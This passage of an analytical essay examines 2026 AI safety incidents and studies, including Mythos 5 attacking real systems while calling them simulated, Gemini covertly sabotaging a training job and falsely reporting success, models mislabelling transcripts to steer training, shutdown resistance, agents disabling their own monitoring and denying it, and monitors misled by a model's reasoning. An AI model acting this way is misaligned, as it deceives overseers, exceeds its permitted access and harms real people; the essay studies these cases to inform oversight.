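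The most informative method was to edit the transcript and rerun the model from the edit. At a point just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This is hard to reconcile with the July reading. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, doubting this should have made it attack less often.

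Mythos 5 did respond when it was told outright that the system was on the public internet. It then never continued by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Because it hardly responded to doubt, it behaved as if real harm had to be almost certain before an alarm was worth heeding, even though stopping would only have left an exercise unfinished.

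In another experiment, Mythos 5's behavior resembled plan continuation bias. The researchers inserted a reminder that the model could interact only with the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. All of these reruns started from a transcript in which the model had already been pursuing the task for some time, so they may overstate how often it would misbehave from a fresh start.

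Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these actions, the tools' output described the environment as real. But the tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found nothing to show that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, so it is still unclear whether the model in some sense knew the environment was real.

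### The other three models

In July, the most hopeful evidence came from the internal research model, which had stopped by itself. When the researchers reran it from the point where it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so Anthropic had mistaken one lucky outcome for a sign of how newer models behave.

This model had at least investigated whether the internet was real, although it reached the wrong answer. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without a penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target had shut down.

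Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack, and almost never questioned that assumption. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference. But when the researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the system fell from about 69% to 23%. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

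The early version of Opus 4.6 fits Anthropic's original explanation best. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to quit did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. However, it never checked whether it had permission to enter the systems it attacked, so the faulty harness doesn't fully explain its behavior.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the* still attributes the incidents to one failure in how companies obtain and run their tests, rather than to four separate failures by models. The incidents do share this cause, and Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the exercises would have prevented all four. But the open connection explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why Mythos 5 carried on when it had reasoned that the target might be real.

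### How the same reasoning misled a monitor and the company

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The monitor had accepted the model's explanation that nothing was real, so nothing could be harmed. Other safeguards did better, including newly built monitors that block actions as they happen, which caught the behaviour reliably.

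Mythos 5 kept wrongly describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic's staff largely accepted that description in July, and so did the monitor when Anthropic later tested it. Their agreement added little evidence that the description was true, because both relied on what the model had written.

Anthropic had also read an earlier sign as harmless. While developing Mythos 5, it trained two versions. One included exercises that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other left these exercises out, partly because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

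Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Its reading of the test scores was defensible, because such a small difference is weak evidence. The larger problem was that its tests had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution, so they could not have shown how the two versions would differ in that situation. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a version with more exercises of this general kind. On a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

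### Newer models and the independent investigation

To find out how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and recorded how often each model did something severely harmful in it:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
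| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the successors to Mythos 5, did much better than Mythos 5 on this test but no better than several older models, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a step in a steady improvement. Results were more encouraging on tests of whether models try to leave their sandboxes. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none, while rates for the other five models ranged from 26% to 70%.

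The rates in the hacking exercise are hard to interpret. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. Also, whenever a model did serious harm, its reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that accurately recognises a simulation can therefore produce the same result as one that convinces itself it is in a simulation regardless of the evidence, and only the second would be dangerous on the real internet.

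Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short assessment published by three METR researchers in October, covers part of Anthropic's August risk report and is based only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but made no redactions. For now, most of the evidence that Anthropic misread its models comes from Anthropic. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its new reading of the most serious incident.

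## What do tests that show deception or resistance in AI models establish?

Anthropic explained the same incidents in two different ways within six weeks, and researchers also disagree about why models deceive people or resist control in tests. The tests usually establish that a model behaves like this in a particular set-up, and roughly how often, but few establish why. The reason matters because it affects where else the behaviour is likely to appear and what would stop it. For example, clearer instructions would help if a model had misunderstood its task, but would do little if it had an aim of its own.

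### Six readings of the same behaviour

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that researchers who describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, often claim more than their evidence supports. They point out that the same output can come from ambiguous instructions, role-play, a trained habit of finishing tasks or a real internal goal. The test or its grader may also have produced the result, or the model may be imitating stories about AI in its training text.

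| Reading | What its supporters think is happening | Experiment that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned disposition | The model pursues a motive of its own against its instructions | Run the five experiments below; the behaviour should survive all of them |
| Role-play | The model continues the story in the prompt and plays the character it implies | Keep the facts and the tools, but remove the drama and the model's supposed history |
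| Drive to finish the task | Training rewarded finished tasks, so the model removes whatever is in the way | Offer an acceptable way to give up, or let another model finish the task |
| Confusion over instructions | Two instructions conflict, and the model follows the wrong one | State which instruction has priority |
| Artefact of the test or grader | The model recognises a test and reacts to that, or the grader misjudges what it did | Score the same transcripts with other graders, and rerun the test in a setting the model cannot tell from real use |
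| Imitation of AI stories | The model learned from fiction and commentary how a threatened AI behaves | Train two copies, one without such text, and give both the same test |

Each of the last five experiments should change the result mainly if the reading it tests is correct, so together they can separate any two of the six readings. In practice, the experiments overlap. For example, a prompt without drama also gives the model less evidence that it is being tested. Role-play and imitation of stories are especially hard to tell apart, because a model that plays a threatened AI presumably learned the role from its training text. Only the retraining experiment would separate them cleanly, but it is expensive.

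More than one reading of a test result can be true. If developers did not intend a model to finish tasks regardless of the consequences, a drive to do so is misalignment, even though it involves no wish to survive or escape. A model that is role-playing can also cause real damage if it has real tools.

### Shutdown resistance

Schlatter and colleagues, who were investigating self-preservation, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown. According to Gupta and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task.

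The ambiguity arises because the model is told to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. If the prompt does not specify which instruction takes priority, a model that disables the shutdown may simply have misjudged what the user wants. The behavior Schlatter and colleagues observed is a safety problem whatever its cause, since people often give conflicting instructions. But it is weak evidence of self-preservation, because a model with no interest in its own survival could behave the same way.

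Telling a model which instruction takes priority would test whether it resists shutdown out of confusion. If it still resisted, researchers could test ending the task and ending the model separately. In the first version, shutdown would cancel the task but the model would go on to other work. In the second, another model would finish the task but the original would be permanently deleted. A model driven to finish its task should resist mainly in the first version, and one trying to preserve itself should resist mainly in the second.

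### Sabotage in a simulated research lab

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) followed up earlier experiments in which models had blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. The follow-up used Petri, a tool in which one AI model simulates the users and computer systems that the tested model interacts with.

In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent for a fictional project at an AI company. The team planned to train a model in a way that removed its internal representations of introspection. The project's files showed that Gemini had objected twice, and that the project lead had then restricted where it could post. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert people, who would restart it, so it should intervene "subtly". It planted a file of zeros where the training program would load it in place of the approved data. The job ran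 for three hours without removing anything, and Gemini reported that the job had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid its intervention in 11 of them. Among eleven other models, each also run 20 times, Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once and the other ten never did, although many of them openly blocked or changed the job. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of covert sabotage in this scenario could plausibly be from about 34% to 74%.

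A drive to finish the task is a poor explanation, because Gemini sabotaged the task. Simple confusion is also unlikely, because Gemini reasoned about how to avoid notice and wrote a misleading report. Role-play is harder to exclude because the scenario supplied the motive. Gemini read that it had already protested and that its manager had overruled it, and covert resistance is a natural next step in that story. Researchers could test for role-play by attributing the objections to a human colleague or leaving them out.

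But the other models were given much the same scenario, and nearly all of them acted openly or complied. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the scenario to rank models because they had adjusted it while testing it on certain models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These adjustments cannot fully explain Gemini's secrecy, since Opus 4.5 intervened in eight runs and disclosed it every time.

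Gemini also voiced suspicion that it was in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, more than any other model. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). That difference is far too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage, and the comparison misses any suspicion that Gemini did not write down. Lynch and colleagues could not rule out that Gemini's secrecy and its suspicion both came from recognising the scenario as a test.

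Another scenario shows why a single transcript is weak evidence of a stable aim. The founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In 13 of 20 runs, the model altered or created records that could conceal evidence. In another run, it sent the founder's private information to a lawyer and warned his investors.

### Reversing the stakes

In their best-controlled experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, such as a request to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". They varied one sentence in the prompt. In one version, they told the models that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In a second, they attached that consequence to the label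 "compliant", and in a third they mentioned no consequence.

When the correct label would discourage refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. Its error rate was 27.8% when no consequence was stated and 16.7% when the consequence was reversed. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. The transcripts and correct answers were the same throughout, so a misreading of the transcripts cannot explain the difference.

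Confusion over the rubric explains some of the errors. When the prompt stated no consequence, the judges often argued that refusing a harmful order complied with some higher rule. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to. When the researchers added an option to decline, some Claude models still chose the wrong label, at rates from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

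This is fairly strong evidence that the models changed labels to influence training, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in an ordinary grading job, because some of them described the prompt as an attempt to manipulate them. Researchers could instead mention the labels' effect on training in routine documentation and see whether the models still changed them. Models from other companies made far fewer of these labeling errors, but the transcripts featured values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

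### How much depends on the grader

AI models often grade these tests, so a biased or inconsistent judge can distort the evidence. Gupta and colleagues measured this for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They scored the same answers several times, changing which model judged them and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The share of answers scored as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two studies could therefore report rates that differ more than threefold for models that behaved identically.

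Researchers also trained a small model on harmless but unusual material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar themes, 4.52% did. If a study finds a rate of 5% after training on harmful examples, it therefore needs a comparison with harmless ones before researchers can attribute that rate to the harmful content.

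High agreement between AI and human graders does not establish that a model was deceptive either. For one deception benchmark, the reported agreement was 97.1%, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive.

Grading is a smaller problem when the behaviour is a visible act. Anyone can check the published transcripts to see whether Gemini replaced the file. A different grading threshold could shift a few borderline cases, but it is unlikely to explain why one model acted covertly in 11 of 20 runs and ten others did so in none of 200.

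### The comparison with ape language

In the 1970s, several research teams taught chimpanzees and other apes to sign, and some reported that the animals were forming sentences. Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee named Nim, later studied video recordings and concluded that Nim had largely been copying and responding to his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) see similar mistakes in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of hidden goals. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, Summerfield's team argue that researchers in both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and described mental states without justification.

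The comparison is a good reason to check whether the behaviour came from the tester, as Gemini's may have come from the history of objections. Later work answers some of the criticism. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times and published every transcript from the sabotage scenario, so their evidence is more than anecdotal, although they did search for striking failures. Gupta and colleagues share many of the concerns but do not reject the use of human terms. They want stronger claims to have stronger evidence, so a researcher who claims to know why a model did something needs more evidence than one who reports only what it did.

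The analogy with ape language research is also weaker in two respects. Researchers can copy an AI model, reset it and change one sentence of its prompt, which they could not do with a chimpanzee. And an ape has not learned a language if it only imitates sentences, but a model's sabotage damages the work even if it is only imitation.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw deception directed at real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised action on the real internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment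 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that after an outside developer warned about the code, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it, then tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

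Faulty instructions partly explain the behavior. Some prompts forbade access to the network needed for the intended solution, and in seven of ten such runs Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route, according to XenoSpectrum. Nobody had told the models not to deceive people, either. But AISI found that Mythos 5 also acted outside its task in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. In August, AISI was still unsure whether the model had understood that the people were real.

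Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

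After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs that had all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Ignorance of the facts is therefore a poor explanation for the attacks. The model may still have been confused about what it was permitted to do, since a direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks.

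For other models, the result depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the most likely cause is a drive to finish the task, which biased the model's reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave many bad arguments that he was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. This is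 weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so arguments that he was real were more likely to be sound. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, which is better evidence that something other than poor reasoning ability was responsible.

In a separate AISI analysis, every model sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which supports the view that training matters. Researchers could give Mythos 5 an acceptable way to abandon the exercise to help distinguish a drive to finish from a broader disregard for people. If it continued anyway, a drive to finish would explain its behavior less completely.

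### Did newer models improve or recognise the test?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
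| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the opportunity were easier. Opus 4.8 also scored zero, but that figure may be too low because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

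Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the Claude models released after Mythos 5 did so much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models much more often. The newer models' stated reason for stopping, that an attack was out of scope, does not settle the question, because a model that was cautious only because it recognised a test would also give that reason.

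Recognition could explain the whole improvement only if the models recognised the test in almost every run. Suppose Opus 5 would attack in 60% of runs when it did not suspect a test, as Mythos 5 did, and never when it did suspect one. To bring its overall rate down to 1%, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. For Mythos 5.1, the figure would be 99.5%. Such high rates seem unlikely if models usually write down their suspicions, but they may not. Better training and recognition could also each explain part of the drop.

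Anthropic bases its case partly on an experiment described earlier, in which extra alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning. The experiment is direct evidence that training can help, but it doesn't directly show that training caused all of this improvement.

Järviniemi and colleagues also measured simulation awareness, a model's belief that its surroundings are not real. Simulation awareness can exaggerate a danger, because the model may attack more readily than it would in actual use, whereas awareness of an alignment test can hide one. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' results were fabricated, which makes its 32% result particularly hard to interpret. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour when a model has called its surroundings simulated. Mythos 5 also called real people simulated, and OpenAI has found such reasoning in 0.76%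 of its internal use of models.

Researchers could settle the dispute by making the exercises more realistic until the newer models suspected a test as rarely as Mythos 5 did, then comparing attack rates. If the newer models' rates stayed near zero, improved training would be the better explanation. This may be feasible, because AISI has built a simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company in which models consider that they might be in a test much less often than they do in the standard version of Petri.

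Researchers also need to measure how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post argues that Anthropic revealed little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit results for the effect of test awareness.

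Counting how often models write that they suspect a test may become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. Newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model did not recognise one.

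### OpenAI's two monitoring cases

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

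Over-persistence is another name for the drive to finish a task. "Benign" describes this motive better than its effect, because developers lose the same visibility whether an agent switches off its monitoring to work faster or to hide something. The motive still matters for predicting what the agent will do next, and OpenAI could test for it by rerunning the agents with an ordinary program that obstructs the work as much as the monitoring did. An over-persistent agent should disable both about equally often. Disabling the monitoring much more often would suggest an aversion to oversight itself. Adding an explicit instruction to leave the monitoring on would test whether the agents had misunderstood their permissions.

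The false denial needs a separate test, because an agent can be wrong about its earlier actions, especially if it is working from a summary. OpenAI could show the agent a complete log of its actions and then ask again. If the agent admitted them, its first denial may have been an honest mistake, or it may have seen no point in lying any longer. A second denial would be much harder to explain as a mistake.

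## Do the lessons of these accidents carry over to AI?

The accidents are a fairly good guide to how people at an AI company might misread a sign of misalignment, but a poor guide to how likely the danger is, because a language model differs from a valve or an oil well in ways that change what its signs mean.

### Where the cases match

A narrow version of the analogy is the easiest to test. It predicts that people will carry on for too long when they can see a system only through indirect indicators, each warning sign has an innocent explanation, stopping is costly, and nobody has decided beforehand what would count as failure. All four conditions were present on the Deepwater Horizon. The prediction is about the people reading the signs, so it could be correct even if the AI models they are watching are harmless.

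OpenAI's handling of the June 27 alert fits most of this description. Its staff could see network scanning and a message board, but not what the agents were aiming at. Scanning was normal in a hacking test. OpenAI introduced its rule for pausing on unexplained alerts only after the breach.

Commercial pressure is harder to establish. Outsiders cannot tell whether cost or schedule influenced OpenAI's decision to let the test continue. Anthropic did consider usability when choosing between two versions of Mythos 5, but it had little reason, based on the alignment scores, to choose the version it rejected.

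AI developers have also changed their minds without a newcomer taking over. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its incidents within six weeks. In August 2026 it also raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document. These revisions are evidence against a lasting fixation, though Anthropic withdrew its explanation only after its models had broken into real systems.

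### A system that can recognise a test

One of the main lessons of Macondo, that a crew in doubt should repeat the test, is weaker for AI. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, whereas the relief valve at Three Mile Island behaved the same way whether or not anyone was checking it.

Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in half of the tests it fails to recognise as tests and in none of those it recognises, while an aligned model misbehaves by accident in 1% of tests. If the misaligned model never recognised a test, ten clean results in a row would cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of about 900. If it recognised nine tests in ten, they would cut the odds by only about a third. The real reduction would probably be even smaller, because a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise others like it.

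Researchers can rerun a model from the moment it made a decision, but they rely heavily on the model's chain of thought to interpret the result. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, found that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than expected.

### What counts as a normal reading

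An engineer can calculate that water at 1,100 psi boils at about 557°F, or that a sealed Macondo well should have released about 3.5 barrels. No comparable theory predicts how often a well-aligned model should alter a file without permission or mistake a real network for a simulation. Researchers therefore compare models with each other, which can show that one of them is unusual but would miss a fault they all share.

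Some AI tests have also reached the end of their scales, as several instruments did at Three Mile Island. The blogger reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score so near the top that the tests can no longer measure further improvement.

The base rate is a harder problem. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues, partly from its experience with earlier models, that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. But even a perfect record would be limited evidence. If one model in seven had this kind of misalignment, a developer would still have about a 5% chance of producing 20 models in a row without it. Anthropic also acknowledges that models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case experience with earlier models would be weak evidence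 about the next one.

Anthropic's three further arguments concern the results of deliberately adversarial training, how it trained these particular models and its assessment of their alignment. It concludes from each of the four arguments that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if they were independent. But Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the evidence from its current assessment, and from its experience with earlier models to the extent that this experience came from tests.

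The accident crews considered harmless explanations one at a time and did not notice how unlikely it was that all of them were true. A developer can make the opposite mistake with reassuring evidence by treating several results as independent when they share a weakness.

### How much time developers have

The pilots of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes to respond. OpenAI had about two months, from its agents' first note on May 12 to their break-in at Hugging Face on July 11. Stress and noise explain much less of a misreading that lasts for weeks.

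A different problem for developers is the amount of material to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff discovered the January incident only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each flagged transcript. Using Claude was sensible, but a model may share blind spots with the models it reviews. One of Anthropic's monitors had already accepted Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated.

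In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) warn that AI systems act faster than people can respond, so by the time people detect a severe failure, it may be too late to contain it. Developers can take weeks to decide what a pattern of behaviour means, but to stop individual harmful actions they need something closer to the reactor's automatic shutdown, which does not depend on a diagnosis.

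### Would a smaller incident prompt action?

People who work on AI policy use the term "warning shot" for a lesser incident that might prompt action before a worse one. They disagree about whether to count on such an incident.

Some expect people to explain away early AI incidents. First reports are usually confused and several ordinary causes seem to fit, so most people may have lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. If incidents worsen gradually, each may look only slightly worse than the last. An attack that used AI might even lead governments to buy more AI for defence. There may also be no useful warning if a capable misaligned model behaves well until it is confident of succeeding.

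Others think warnings are likely enough to prepare for. Developers replace their models often, so a misaligned model might act early, before retraining changed its aims. Models are also much better at some things than others, and one might overestimate its abilities and fail visibly. On this view, companies and governments should agree beforehand on what an event would mean and have a response ready.

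The history of Davis-Besse supports both sides. The valve failure there in 1977 led to a written warning but no new instructions for operators. By 1985 they had learned in training to distrust the valve, so the operator who misread its position had an easy response ready.

A third group worries about false alarms. If safety researchers present a weak result as proof of danger, their audience may discount a stronger one later (the cry-wolf effect). Researchers who believe the danger is enormous also have a motive to overstate ambiguous evidence. Publishing full transcripts, the success rate and the results from comparison models would partly address these problems by letting sceptics check the evidence.

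The Hugging Face breach was an early test of these predictions. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argued that self-serving hype about an AI going rogue was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that other critics of the industry also blame security lapses for many of the year's incidents.

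Better isolation would probably have prevented the breach, as the critics say. But weak isolation doesn't fully explain the breach, because the agents all had the same access and some refused to take part.

The breach did lead to action, including Anthropic's search of its own records. After a separate incident in its own testing, the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the conditions it set for resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs them. The institute was ready to resume most testing by October 1. Both organisations could act without first settling whether the models had dangerous aims. The critics' explanation matters most for measures that depend on that question, such as limits on training more capable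 models.

### Setting thresholds in advance

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list indicators, the developments they would expect to see before an attack, and then look for indications, which are evidence that those developments are happening. (Elsewhere in this account, an indication is what an instrument shows.) For AI they propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. They then define six warning levels:

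| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
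| 5 | Control has fundamentally failed, with harm on a large scale |

The levels would be hard to apply. In one of the report's own examples, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025, against repeated instructions, and created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this an isolated event, which suggests Level 2. But they also find three indicators in it, along with concealment and harm, which are Level 4 conditions. It is unclear from the wording whether a case must meet all the Level 4 conditions or only one.

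The Hugging Face breach is just as hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, as Level 1 requires, but it harmed a real company, so two analysts who agree on every fact could still rate it three levels apart.

Several of the indicators also assume a motive for the behaviour they describe. The report classes the sabotage of a shutdown script as self-preservation, although unclear instructions and a drive to finish the task could explain much of it. Unauthorised resource acquisition is easier to recognise, because unexpected network connections and permission requests appear in logs whatever the motive. A threshold based on such acts would require less interpretation.

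Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not assign a response to each level or say which level applies today, though they plan to cover mitigation in later publications. They also warn that future systems may fail in ways nobody has listed, and that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. Without agreed responses, the scale resembles the negative pressure test at Macondo, where nobody had discussed what would happen if the well failed.

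Anthropic has a numerical threshold, but it measures the pace of AI research, not misalignment. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

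Even a numerical measure left room for disagreement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. That version described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

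No one can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A threshold like this needs a rule for unclear results, such as the drilling expert's principle that a tie counts as a failed test. Under that rule, Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed in August and taken whatever step the threshold called for. In early November, Anthropic was still telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thought Anthropic had already met it.

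It also matters who can change the threshold and who can check it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between its February and August risk reports, whereas an American oil company needs a regulator's approval to change the pass criteria for a negative pressure test. METR gives outsiders some protection. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation, much as Mark Hafle had to trust Don Vidrine's account of the pressure test.

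### Getting a concern to someone who can act

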